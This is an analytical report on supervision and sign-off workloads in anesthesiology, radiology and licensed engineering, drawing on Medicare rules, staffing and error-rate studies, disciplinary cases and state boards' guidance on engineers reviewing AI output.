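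- examine the patient beforehand
- prescribe the anesthesia plan
- take part personally in the most demanding stages, including putting the patient under and waking them
- make sure that a qualified person does the rest
- check on the patient at frequent intervals
- stay physically present in case of an emergency
- provide care afterwards

This limit is a condition of payment, and a doctor may lawfully oversee more operations for less money. CMS's *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017), a set of billing instructions from the agency that runs Medicare, sets the fee for each operation at half the solo rate when a doctor directs two, three or four. With more than four, the fee drops to three "base units" per operation, plus one more if the doctor was present when anesthesia began. A two-hour operation worth five base units adds eight units for time, so a doctor working alone earns 13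 units. Directing four such operations earns 26, and overseeing five earns only 15 to 20. In this example, total pay rises from two operations to four and falls at the fifth.

CMS counts every overlapping operation towards the limit, including those on patients with other insurance. Residents, doctors still training in the specialty, count towards Medicare's limit like anyone else, but the body that accredits their training programs allows an anesthesiologist to supervise no more than two of them at once. An anesthesiologist's limit could therefore be two or four, depending on who gives the anesthetic.

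This cap comes close to limiting output, unlike a cap on PAs. Each nurse anesthetist stays with one patient, so a limit of four operations is also a limit of four patients at a time.

### When several patients need the doctor at once

Whether a doctor can carry out all seven duties in four rooms depends on timing. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. It counted the patients at a critical stage, such as going under, waking up or running dangerously low on oxygen, in each minute of the day. It then calculated how often there would have been too few anesthesiologists to attend them all, generously assuming that any anesthesiologist could step into any room.

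With one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, there would have been a shortage lasting at least five minutes on 35% of days, and with one for every three rooms, on 99% of days. Nearly all the shortages came before 8 a.m., when most rooms start their first operation. The average first patient needed 22 minutes of the anesthesiologist's presence, so an anesthesiologist working alone with four rooms due to start at the same time would reach the last one 66 minutes late.

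Such a shortage usually delays a patient and annoys the surgeon, but it could be dangerous if two patients deteriorated at once. Some of the researchers' colleagues thought the doctor didn't need to be in the room for straightforward cases with an experienced nurse anesthetist, as long as help was close by. If they are right, the study overstates the number of doctors needed. A 2024 review in the *Journal of Clinical Anesthesia*, *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed...*, concluded that hospitals need more staff to avoid delays than to protect patients.

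Hospitals can reduce the clashes by staggering the first operations or bringing in extra anesthesiologists early. If critical stages before 8 a.m. are excluded, one doctor for three rooms would not have been enough on 14% of days. Including lunch and other breaks raised the figure to 62%, so a hospital that wanted to save on doctors would need more nurse anesthetists to cover the breaks.

The study also shows a weakness in the formula N = Q × f × t ÷ H, which adds up the hours of checking over a year. That works for audits or reports that can wait until the afternoon. Where the signer must be present at a particular moment, the number of signers a hospital needs depends on the busiest half-hour of the day, and some of them will have time to spare later.

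### Whether patients do worse when the doctor covers more rooms

Medicare's supervision requirement for nurse anesthetists has been disputed for decades. In January 2001, the agency now called CMS changed the requirement for hospitals in a final rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation*, and that same year it began letting states opt out. Fifteen states had opted out by around 2010, when The Hill published *Docs slam new report urging end of physician supervision for nurse anesthetists*.

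The report in that headline came from RTI, a research institute, which compared patients in opt-out states with those in states that still required supervision and found no increase in risk. *ASA President Offers 6 Observations on Study of CRNAs as Sole Provider of Anesthesia Services*, in Becker's ASC Review, lists objections from the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists. He thought the study overstated how often nurses worked independently because it relied on a billing code for work without medical direction. A department might use that code, for example, when a doctor helped but missed one of the seven duties. The data also did not separate complications of the anesthetic from those of the surgery. AANA, the nurse anesthetists' association, says peer-reviewed evidence repeatedly shows its members provide safe care.

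The RTI study compared supervision with no supervision. For a sign-off ratio, it is more useful to know what happens as one supervisor covers more operations. Burns and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, using records of 866,453 adults who had major non-cardiac surgery at 23 American hospitals between January 2010 and October 2017. From the times at which anesthesiologists signed in and out of each operation, they calculated the average number of operations the doctor was covering during each patient's surgery. They then matched patients so that the groups were similar in health, type of operation and hospital, which left 578,815 for the analysis.

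A bad outcome meant death within 30 days or a serious cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding or infectious complication. The rate was 5.06% when the doctor covered between one and two operations, 5.25% with two to three, and 5.75% with three to four. Compared with the one-to-two group, the odds were 4% higher with two to three operations (95% confidence interval 1% to 8%) and 15% higher with three to four (9% to 21%).

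If the doctor's workload caused all of the difference, moving from three or four rooms to one or two would spare about one patient in 145 a death or serious complication. That would be about 460 of the 67,010 patients in the busiest group.

Nobody assigned the doctors to rooms at random, and matching only accounts for differences that the records capture, so the workload may not be the cause. A hospital that has an anesthesiologist cover four rooms may also be short of ward nurses or recovery beds that day, and patients could do worse because of that. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that anesthesiologists think covering four rooms should be reserved for situations where it's safe. Michigan's own hospital rarely has one doctor cover four rooms. If departments use four-room coverage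 for patients who look healthier in ways the records miss, the true effect of the workload is larger than the study found.

The steady rise from the lighter to the heavier groups is what we would expect if workload mattered, and the sample is very large. But the outcome measure has the same fault that the anesthesiologists found in the RTI study, because it includes infections and bleeding that may have nothing to do with the anesthetic. The team says that the findings may not apply to other types of surgery and that other researchers need to replicate them. *Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio and Surgical Outcome*, a letter from Amsterdam by Hermanides, Schober and Avis (2023), commented on the study, and Kheterpal, Burns and Mashour (2023) replied. On balance, the study is moderately good evidence that patients do a little worse when one doctor covers more than three rooms, and weak evidence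 of any harm from covering two to three. It also suggests that the legal limit of four is above the load that careful departments choose.

### From the ceiling to the usual load

The sizes of the four groups in Burns and colleagues' study give a rough measure of how far below the limit anesthesiologists usually work. When a doctor covers three operations at once, each uses a third of that doctor's time, so the number of doctors needed per operation is one divided by the number covered. The study reports a range for each group, and the table assumes the midpoint.

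| Operations covered at once | Patients | Share of patients | Assumed average | Doctors per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,555 | 8% | 1 | 1.00 |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 43% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 37% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 12% | 3.5 | 0.29 |

Weighting the last column by patients gives 0.55 doctors per operation, or about 1.8 operations per doctor. At that load, a hospital with 24 rooms running would need 13 anesthesiologists. At the legal limit of four, it would need only six. The estimate is crude because it treats all operations as equally long and because the matched sample leaves out a third of the original records. The data are also at least nine years old, and according to Michigan's account, anesthesia teams are coming under pressure to take on more patients. Even if the load had since risen to 2.5 operations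 per doctor, the hospital would still need ten doctors.

Measured the same way, a lead audit partner answers for about 21 hours of other people's work per hour of their own, and an anesthesiologist for about two. The partner can review most of the work after it is done, but the anesthesiologist has to be there when something goes wrong.

For PAs and nurse practitioners, an estimator has to find the usual load some other way, such as from payroll records or a survey of clinics. Suppose a survey found that California's supervising doctors had two PAs each on average. The state's 18,000 PAs would then have 9,000 supervising doctors, four times the legal minimum of 2,250. Most of those doctors would spend the bulk of their week on their own patients. To convert their supervision into full-time jobs, the estimator would also need the number of patients each PA sees, the share of charts the doctor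 reads and the minutes per chart. A headcount cap includes none of these figures, which is also why it transfers so badly to AI agents. If each PA sees 4,000 patients a year and the doctor reviews 10% of the charts at three minutes each, supervising two PAs takes 40 hours a year. Across 9,000 doctors that is 360,000 hours, or 240 full-time jobs at 1,500 hours each.

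## Starting from volume: how many scans a radiologist reads

A radiologist looks at every scan they sign for, so the review fraction, f, is 100% and the formula reduces to the number of scans a year divided by the number one radiologist reads in a year. An estimator doesn't have to guess what share of charts is reviewed, as with supervising doctors, but does have to check that "a scan" means the same thing in both numbers, because it often doesn't.

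### What a radiologist signs

A radiologist's signed report becomes the permanent record on which other doctors base the patient's treatment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. issues standards on image reading by nonradiologists*. The signer is responsible for more than the question that prompted the scan. Under the *Draft reporting standards* of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, whoever writes the report should also review neighboring organs that appear in the scan, so a radiologist looking for a kidney stone should notice a tumor at the bottom of the lung.

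Usually nobody examines the images a second time. In *The practice of radiology needs to change*, Maskell, a former president of the College, traces this habit to a time when an examination had only a few images and took a minute or two to interpret. Some scans now contain thousands of images and take half an hour or longer to interpret. Maskell wants a compulsory second reader for high-stakes scans, such as those for suspected cancer. In the formula, f would be 200% for those scans, so they would need twice as many signers.

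In teaching hospitals, a trainee often drafts the report. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* (2022) cites research in which a radiologist's output of X-ray reports fell by nearly half when they also had to teach a junior trainee in the same session. A senior trainee might raise output by about as much. So the signer's time per scan, t, depends heavily on how good the draft is, and this is presumably also true when software writes it.

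### Studies, images and relative value units

Most published figures count studies, also called exams. A wrist X-ray and a chest CT scan each count as one study. Other figures count images. American practices often count relative value units (RVUs), which are weights that Medicare and other insurers use to pay doctors for different kinds of work.

According to the College's planning figures, a department can expect a radiologist to report 80 X-rays in a four-hour session, or 10 CT scans of two body parts each. The table shows both sessions in each unit, assuming two images per X-ray, 700 per CT scan, and weights of 0.2 and 1.8 RVUs, which are roughly the American values for a chest X-ray and a CT of the abdomen and pelvis.

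| Unit | Session of X-rays | Session of CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 80 | 10 |
| Images | 160 | 7,000 |
| RVUs | 16 | 18 |
| Hours | 4 | 4 |

The X-ray reader read eight times as many studies as the CT reader, but the CT reader read 44 times as many images. Both worked for four hours, and RVUs come closest to reflecting that equal time.

RVUs have problems too. An American Medical Association committee reviews the weights every year and has lowered several for radiology, as RSNA's *Workload And Burnout* explains, so a radiologist whose work hasn't changed can appear to be doing less. The Dutch paper *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours* points out that the weights also ignore the number and resolution of the images in a scan, both of which have grown. Because the weights determine pay, they can influence which scans get read first. Researchers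 quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) think this is one reason waits for X-ray reports have grown faster than waits for CT and MRI.

Some European planners base radiologist staffing on the hours a machine is in use rather than the number of scans. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, for example, allots 1.5 hours of a radiologist's time to each hour of CT-guided procedures, such as biopsies. This is convenient for a hospital buying a scanner, but it only works while the number of patients per machine hour stays the same.

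### How many scans radiologists read now

The best recent American figures come from Matthew Davenport of Michigan Medicine and colleagues, who analyzed 46 million exams read by nearly 1,600 radiologists at about 170 sites in 19 states. According to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* (2025), the average radiologist read 49.1 exams a day in 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024. By the end of that period, radiologists worked about 39.1 days a quarter, or about 156 a year, which works out to roughly 7,700 exams a year each.

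A rougher calculation gives the same answer. The number of radiologists at these sites rose by nearly a quarter to almost 1,100, so it averaged about 1,000. Dividing 46 million exams by 1,000 radiologists and six years gives about 7,700 exams per radiologist per year.

Total exams grew by 31% over the period, almost 5% a year, and the sites handled much of the increase by adding radiologists. The average was stable, but individual workloads changed a lot. One quarter of the radiologists went from 56.6 exams a day to 73.9 and also worked 20% more days, so by 2024 they were reading about 13,700 exams a year. Another quarter went from nearly 79 a day to 54. The researchers call these the top and bottom quartiles, but the bottom group started well above the top one, so they evidently sorted radiologists by change in volume. Some of the gap is probably ordinary fluctuation, because a radiologist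 who had an unusually busy 2018 was likely to read fewer scans later.

Britain has good data on radiologists' time, which can be used to estimate how many scans they read. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every department replied, consultants (fully qualified specialists) spent 48% of their time reporting. A typical full-time contract is 42 hours a week, so they report for about 20 hours, or five four-hour sessions. Assuming a 42-week working year, that gives about 850 reporting hours a year (H). At the planning rates, a consultant could report about 17,000 X-rays a year, 3,400 CT scans of one body part, or 1,300 CT scans of four body parts. The number of scans one consultant can read in a year therefore varies about 13-fold with the type of scan.

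The College also found that the workload is growing faster than the workforce. Complex scans, mostly CT and MRI, rose by 9% in England in the year to March 2025, while the number of consultants in the UK rose by 4.3% between 2024 and 2025. Over five years, complex scans grew by an average of 5.9% a year and consultants by 3.9%, so scans per consultant rose by about 2% a year. Dividing all the scans by all the consultants would overstate how many each one reads. Heads of department estimate that their own staff report only 62% of CT scans within contracted hours, while outside companies report 28% and staff working paid overtime report the other 10%.

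British data also show how much t varies with circumstances. The College drew its planning figures for CT and MRI from three years of records on 187 radiologists in the East Midlands. For a CT scan of one body part, the average time between opening the report and approving it was 15 minutes during office hours and 10 minutes at other times. When radiologists read scans in their own time and were paid for each one, the average was 7 minutes. They may have worked faster, but they also had fewer interruptions. Using 7 minutes instead of 15 would cut the estimated number of signers by more than half.

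The software timed only the writing of the report, not any time spent looking at images beforehand. The College allowed for this when it set the planning figures, and the allowance matters most for large scans. The software recorded 18 minutes for a CT of four body parts, but the planning figure of six per session works out to 40 minutes each.

### Errors on busy shifts

Measured volumes don't show whether radiologists read that many scans well. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, examined this at one large American academic hospital, using its records of errors in reading CT and MRI scans of the brain and spine from 2014 to 2020. The hospital found some errors when somebody corrected a report, and others through routine checks in which each radiologist on duty re-read three scans a computer had picked at random. Other specialists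 had to confirm any mistake found in those checks.

The researchers found 643 errors by 16 specialists, or 2.36 for every 1,000 scans read, and 92% of the errors mattered for the patient. They grouped shifts by the number of scans read, from 11 upwards, and divided the errors in each group by the total scans read in it. They then searched for the cut-offs that best separated low-error shifts from high-error ones, using two, three and four groups.

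| Grouping | Scans per shift | Detected errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | Up to 26 | 1.59 |
| | 27 or more | 2.58 |
| Three groups | Up to 19 | 1.34 |
| | 20–28 | 1.88 |
| | 29 or more | 2.60 |
| Four groups | Up to 24 | 1.59 |
| | 25–66 | 2.44 |
| | 67–90 | 3.03 |
| | 91 or more | 2.07 |

The paper reports that the error rate was "226% higher" on shifts of 67 to 90 scans than on shifts of up to 19, but the rate of 3.03 is 2.26 times 1.34, or 126% higher. The two rates also come from different groupings. The paper makes a similar mistake in claiming that limiting shifts to 19 scans could reduce errors by 57%. The rate of 1.34 is 57% of the overall rate of 2.36, so the reduction would be 43%.

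Even after these corrections, errors were clearly more common on busy shifts, but it is much less clear where a limit should go. The difference between shifts of up to 19 scans and shifts of 20 to 28 was not statistically significant, and the lowest cut-off moved from 19 to 24 to 26 depending on how many groups the researchers divided the shifts into. Choosing the cut-offs that best separate the groups also tends to exaggerate the differences between them. The lower error rate above 91 scans is probably due to chance, because very few shifts were that busy.

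The researchers also counted only the errors that somebody detected. They cite estimates that radiologists make major errors in 2% to 6% of reports, or 20 to 60 per 1,000, so they may have counted as few as one in 25. The comparison between shifts is still valid if errors from quiet and busy days were equally likely to be detected. The researchers also didn't account for the length of the shift, which ranged from 6 to 12 hours, or for how difficult the scans were. Busy shifts probably contained more simple scans, in which case the true effect of volume is larger than the table suggests.

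Reading 1,000 scans takes 53 shifts at 19 scans per shift and 15 shifts at 67. If volume caused the whole difference in detected errors, the slower pace uses 38 more shifts and prevents 1.7 of them, or about 22 extra shifts per error prevented. If undetected errors follow the same pattern, preventing an error takes between one and three extra shifts, which looks worthwhile.

Other evidence on volume is mixed. Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* describes a study in which Ömer Kasalak of the University of Groningen and colleagues examined 49 errors in CT reports. The radiologists' workload averaged 121% of their own norm on the days of the errors, although 15 of the errors fell on days with a below-average load. Part of the 21% excess would appear even if workload had no effect on accuracy, because a radiologist who reads more scans in a day has more chances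 to make a mistake. The review *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missing something by 25%. By that estimate, the two doublings from 19 scans to 76 would raise the risk by 56%, less than half of the increase in the American hospital.

The time of day and the length of the shift also matter. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a 2025 review, errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, radiologists made major mistakes in 0.23% of overnight reports, compared with 0.15% of daytime ones. But *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where radiologists read 20 emergency scans an hour at night and 26 by day, and colleagues corrected slightly fewer of the night reports. The difference was small enough to be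 chance. The College cites a 2018 study in which radiologists made more mistakes in sessions of fewer than 24 reports.

### The limits that exist

In 2012 the Royal College recommended that radiologists read no more than six CT or MRI scans an hour, or two if the scans were complex. In 2022 the Japanese College of Radiology recommended a maximum of four an hour. The American College of Radiology has not issued a limit. These recommendations are not legally binding, unlike the American limit on cervical smear slides.

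People still quote the British figure of six, but in November 2022 the College replaced the 2012 guidance it came from with the planning figures, which are averages for whole departments. The College says managers should not use them as a minimum or maximum for any individual, and that using such figures to manage performance has often been counterproductive. The planning figures were due for review this year.

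The table converts each figure to an eight-hour shift.

| Figure | Scans per hour | Scans in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| UK 2012 limit, any CT or MRI (replaced) | 6 | 48 |
| UK 2012 limit, complex CT or MRI (replaced) | 2 | 16 |
| Japan 2022 limit | 4 | 32 |
| UK 2022 planning figure, CT of one body part | 4 | 32 |
| UK 2022 planning figure, MRI of one body part | 3.5 | 28 |
| UK 2022 planning figure, CT of four body parts | 1.5 | 12 |

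Few radiologists spend the whole working day reading scans. A British consultant who spends 48% of an eight-hour day reporting would read 23 scans at six an hour, or 15 at four. An estimate based on an hourly limit should therefore count only reading hours, because counting the full working day would roughly halve the estimated number of signers.

In *Expected trainee interpretive volumes and potential threats* (2025), American radiologists who run training programs judged 32 to 38.5 cases a day to be a reasonable load for a senior radiologist working with a trainee. Actual practice can be faster. In the oncology review, 80% of 35 radiologists surveyed in the south of France read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift. That is over five an hour, above the Japanese limit.

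### Whether to make a limit mandatory

Ivanovic and colleagues think that radiologists who read brain and spine scans should read 19 to 26 per shift. They argue that this would prevent many errors, which can be very expensive. In American malpractice cases in this specialty in 2019, the median award to winning patients was about $2.9 million.

Some radiologists and vision scientists oppose mandatory limits. They accept that a heavy enough workload must make people less accurate, but they say nobody knows how heavy, so any limit would be arbitrary until researchers have tested whether limits reduce errors. They also doubt that one limit could suit everybody, because some fast readers are accurate and some slow ones are not. In one small experiment, five radiologists who read at twice their usual speed made more major misses on average, but one of the five made fewer.

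They also have a precedent for setting a limit without evidence. New York restricted trainee doctors to 80 hours a week in 1989, and American training programs adopted a national limit in 2003. The head of the commission behind New York's rule later wrote that he had worked out the 80-hour figure informally, on his porch. Trainees slept better afterwards, but researchers who pooled the studies found no consistent benefit to patient safety.

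The opponents' most practical objection is that limiting how many scans each radiologist reads doesn't reduce the number that need reading. If radiologists slow down, they must work longer days or leave scans unread, and patients already face delays. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that the time to get a scan read for traditional Medicare patients rose by 177% between 2014 and 2024, nearly all of it after 2022. In the UK, 79% of department heads in the Royal College of Radiologists' census knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. Going from 32 scans a shift to 26 would take 23% more radiologists, and the College estimates that the UK already has 32% fewer than it needs.

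The opponents are right that the data do not justify a limit of exactly 19 or 26, and Ivanovic and colleagues call for further research. But nobody tested current volumes for safety either, so the lack of trials is not a reason to keep them. The case for a limit is strongest at the extremes. A limit of around 60 scans a shift would affect few radiologists and stop the shifts with the highest error rate. Ivanovic's department began by cutting back its most extreme shifts and did not add any shifts to do so.

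A hospital planner has to pick a volume even if the dispute is never settled. Suppose that each year a hospital produces 50,000 CT and MRI scans of the brain and spine and each radiologist works 156 shifts, as in Davenport's data. The last column uses the error rates from the three-group version of Ivanovic's results, assuming that volume causes the differences.

| Scans per shift | Radiologists needed | Detected errors a year |
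|---|---|---|
| 19 | 16.9 | 67 |
| 26 | 12.3 | 94 |
| 32 | 10.0 | 130 |
| 48 | 6.7 | 130 |

Cutting each shift from 48 scans to 32 takes three more radiologists and prevents no errors in this table, but only because Ivanovic and colleagues put every shift of 29 or more scans into one group. Their four-group version suggests that errors keep rising at higher volumes. Cutting from 32 scans to 19 takes seven more radiologists and halves the number of detected errors. The hospital would need to hire about one radiologist for every nine detected errors prevented each year, and it would also prevent an unknown number of errors that nobody would have found.

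## When the rule gives no number: engineers in responsible charge

Engineering has no headcount caps like those in medicine and no reading counts like those in radiology. An American engineer may seal any number of drawings, by any number of people, as long as the engineer was in responsible charge of the work. Estimating a ratio therefore requires working out what responsible charge obliges the engineer to do and how long that takes.

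### The definition

Every US state and territory has its own licensing board, and the boards act together through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). NCEES writes a model law and model rules that states can copy or change. In the preface to its *Model Rules* (2022), NCEES calls this wording the gold standard for American licensing because a majority of the boards voted for it, but each board can still write its own.

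The model law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. According to a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the engineer must take part from conception to completion and either make the engineering decisions or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing drawings that someone else has finished, without an earlier part in the design, does not count.

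A good engineer can find mistakes in a finished drawing, but the drawing shows only what the designers settled on. Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions* reserves several kinds of decision for the engineer in charge, including which alternatives to investigate, how to compare them, which standards and materials to use, and how to test the result. A finished foundation plan doesn't show that the designer ignored a soil test or never considered piles. A reviewer could check every number on it and still approve a foundation that doesn't suit the ground. Changes are also expensive by that stage, which gives the reviewer a reason to let doubtful choices pass.

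### How Florida, North Carolina and Oregon test for it

Florida's rule includes a test of whether the engineer who sealed the work was in charge of it. The engineer must be able to answer questions about the decisions, such as why the design uses a particular method of analysis or what the alternatives would have cost, in enough detail to leave little doubt that they understood the work and took part in it. They must also be satisfied with the engineering, be able to review the design at any time during its development, and personally know what the technical staff can do.

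Florida requires the engineer to make, or approve in advance, every engineering decision that could affect public health or safety, so the review fraction, f, is 100% for those decisions. The engineer has some discretion over how much of the rest to review. Even standard details, such as those the state transportation department supplies, need enough analysis to assure the engineer that using them is acceptable practice.

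On a large project, several engineers can each be in responsible charge if each exercises independent judgment. Managing staff and budgets doesn't count as responsible charge, so counting a firm's licensed managers could overstate its number of accountable signers.

North Carolina puts the burden of proof on the engineer. According to *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, an article by Tripp, the state board's lawyer, engineers must know the scope and limits of the work, use their authority to change or reject it while it is in progress, be able to answer questions about it, and accept full responsibility for it. They must also keep the records, calculations and drawings that demonstrate this. Tripp considers a ten-question test published by a former board member in 2016 still relevant. Its questions include whether the engineer trained the people doing the work and spent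 enough time during the work to understand its details.

Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* is the most useful of the three for estimating hours because it consists of a list of acts. An engineer shows responsible charge by doing substantially all of the following:

- setting the method of work
- setting quality controls
- communicating with clients
- reviewing designs and calculations
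- correcting errors and supplying what is missing
- making changes to the documents

### Looser rules on who the engineer supervises, and from where

Until May 2024, a North Carolina engineer could be in responsible charge only of the firm's own employees. The amended rule dropped the word "employee", so an engineer can now seal work by subcontractors. Tripp argues that the change increased engineers' responsibilities, because they can no longer satisfy the rule just by putting drafters on the payroll and have to keep records of their supervision. Since the change, a firm's payroll no longer shows the largest number of people its engineers could be supervising.

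Florida's rule lets the engineer in responsible charge be available by email, video call or fax instead of in person. Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's engineering board, writes in *Regulation in the AI Era* that firms there commonly send technical work to teams in other states or countries. The law permits this if a Florida engineer oversees, reviews and seals the work. Raybon warns that remote work has made engineers more likely to stamp drawings without meaningful oversight.

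States disagree about whether each office needs its own engineer. According to the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *The Standard*, a firm must have a resident engineer for every office that offers engineering services, and that engineer can cover only one office. Nevada dropped a similar requirement in 2019, according to the Nevada Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *The Nevada Connection* (2019), so one engineer there can be in responsible charge of several offices. For the 20 small offices in the first section's toy example, which had enough work for 3.3 signers, Alabama's rule would require 20 engineers and Nevada's could allow as few as four.

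Some laws also let an engineer adopt someone else's design. Under a Utah statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, a licensee may seal certain plans after thoroughly reviewing the relevant portion and making any necessary corrections before the plans go to a building official or client. The signer then spends time only on the review and corrections. This is close to the late review that NSPE rejects, so an estimator has to check which rule covers the work.

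### From a list of duties to a ratio

Suppose an office designs small commercial buildings and an engineer spends the following hours on each design. The hours are invented, but the first four duties come from Oregon's list and the last from North Carolina's rule.

| Duty | Engineer's hours per design |
|---|---|
| Setting the method and quality controls | 3 |
| Communicating with the client | 4 |
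| Reviewing the design and calculations | 8 |
| Correcting errors and making changes | 3 |
| Keeping records that prove control | 2 |
| Total | 20 |

Suppose also that each designer finishes eight designs a year, and that the engineer spends 40 hours a year training each designer and learning what that person can do, as Florida's test requires. Each designer then requires 200 hours of the engineer's time a year (8 × 20 + 40). An engineer with 1,500 hours available can supervise 7.5 designers, who produce 60 designs.

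The same calculation would work with hours from real time sheets in place of the invented ones. Breaking the work into duties also shows which ones affect the ratio most. If the engineer reviewed designs twice as fast, each design would take 16 hours instead of 20, and the engineer could supervise 8.9 designers. The time per design would fall by only a fifth because the other duties would take as long as before.

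The weakness of this method is that two engineers could read the same rule and enter very different hours. Oregon's rule doesn't specify how closely to review a calculation. Asking several engineers to time the duties independently would at least show how much their hours differ.

### What disciplinary cases reveal

Plan stamping means sealing work that the engineer did not supervise. Boards seem to prove it with evidence other than the number of plans an engineer sealed, so their cases may not show how many they consider too many. PDH-Pro's *A Tough Lesson*, a blog post by a training company, describes a Kentucky engineer who sealed a plan by a drafter outside the engineer's control and hadn't heard of the project until asked to sign. The penalty was a $5,000 fine and a 60-hour ethics course. In the US Virgin Islands, according to the news site VI Consortium, the board suspended two licenses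 for six months after one man let another use his seal on land surveys. Its evidence included his admission to a board member.

The 2024 *Stipulation and Consent Order* of the Minnesota Board of Architecture, Engineering, Land Surveying, Landscape Architecture, Geoscience and Interior Design gives a fuller account of careless sealing. A contractor had hired a California engineer to prepare plans for solar panels on a Minnesota house. The engineer worked from the contractor's photographs and never visited the house. After the contractor drilled into the roof, the owner noticed wet insulation in the attic.

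A local engineer then found that the plans described roof trusses where the house had rafters, and that they showed no analysis of whether the roof could carry the load. The panels covered 64% of the roof. When coverage exceeds 33%, the building code requires a clear 36-inch gap on each side of the ridge, but the plans showed 18 inches. The board fined the engineer $7,000. It also revoked his Minnesota license but put the revocation on hold while he served probation in California, whose board had disciplined him for incompetence and for aiding an unlicensed engineer.

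He told the Minnesota board that his team had matched the photographs to the drawings, done the calculations and emailed them back "like we normally do for all of our projects". That suggests a routine that could handle many houses, but the order doesn't include how many. The board found substandard work on one house, so the case doesn't establish that every solar plan needs a site visit.

ENR's *Florida Board*, an article in a construction trade magazine, reports that Florida's state board alleges the son of an engineer who died in 2018 kept using his father's seal and forging his signature on building inspections. The complaint has 724 counts, and at up to $5,000 each the fines could reach about $3.6 million.

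Whether one engineer could properly do 724 inspections depends on how long each takes and the period they cover. At two hours each, they take 1,448 hours, which is less than one engineer's working year of 1,500 hours. Spread over four years, they would be about a quarter of a full-time job. The count itself would suggest that nobody had inspected properly only if somebody had signed all of them in one 160-hour month, leaving 13 minutes for each. If the allegations are true, the Florida signatures are invalid because the engineer was dead.

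An estimator could run this calculation in reverse to find an upper limit. If a proper structural check of a solar plan takes at least an hour, an engineer who seals 3,000 plans a year is almost certainly not checking each one properly. This limit is a maximum, like a legal cap, and the number an engineer usually signs is probably much lower.

Disciplinary cases are also a poor sample of normal practice. In the year to June 2025, Florida's board renewed 41,603 engineering licenses, processed 192 complaints about engineering practice and issued 17 final orders, or about one for every 2,400 licenses. It suspended two licenses and revoked none. Engineers usually come to a board's attention because somebody complained, so one who seals hundreds of sound plans without supervising the work may never appear in the records.

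Some penalties could produce better data. An Alabama consent order required a surveyor who also held an engineering license to send the board a list of his projects every quarter for three years. Such lists would show how many projects each signer had, but only for signers who had been disciplined.

### Counting licenses

Dividing the number of unlicensed engineers by the number of licensed ones also gives a rough figure for staff per signer. But license counts overstate the number of people, because many engineers hold licenses in several states. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025), John Greenhalge, who runs Ohio's board, writes that the state has about 30,000 licensed engineers and surveyors, about half of whom live elsewhere. He guesses that well over half of those living in Ohio are also licensed in other states. Florida approved 3,689 license applications in a year when 1,143 people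 passed its professional exam, so many of the new licensees had presumably qualified in another state.

The estimator also has to exclude engineers whose work needs no seal. Many states exempt people who design products for their employer, such as a car manufacturer. Suppose a state has 30,000 licenses, as Ohio does, and 80,000 working engineers, of whom 35,000 have exempt jobs and no license. The last two figures are invented.

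| Method | Engineers without a license | Engineers with one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every license as a resident engineer | 50,000 | 30,000 | 1.7 |
| Count only licensees who live in the state | 65,000 | 15,000 | 4.3 |
| Also leave out exempt jobs | 30,000 | 15,000 | 2.0 |

The final ratio of 2.0 is probably still too low, because some licensed engineers never seal anything and others work under a colleague who does. Like every ratio of people, it would be of little use for estimating how many designs an engineer could seal if software produced them.

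### The boards' positions on AI

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors has taken the most relaxed position. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software. Engineers may use it if they review the output for accuracy and completeness, stay within their own competence and protect clients' data. The board saw no need for a new rule.

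NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at its annual meeting in August 2025. Under it, licensed engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, oversee all critical processes, and perform independent checks before anyone uses an AI's output. They should also document the methods, data and assumptions so that others can verify the results. The statement is not binding by itself, and NCEES asked state boards to write more specific rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) includes the full text and a January 2026 letter to engineers explaining that the statement is not part of Idaho's law or rules.

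The North Carolina state board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) go further. Engineers must be able to reproduce the AI's output without using any AI program. They may give the AI only data that a licensee has verified, and they must keep records of the inputs, how they assessed the tool and how they validated the results.

Florida's board has not gone beyond its general rule. Raybon asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. She answers that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for the work. That settles who is liable but not how much checking is enough.

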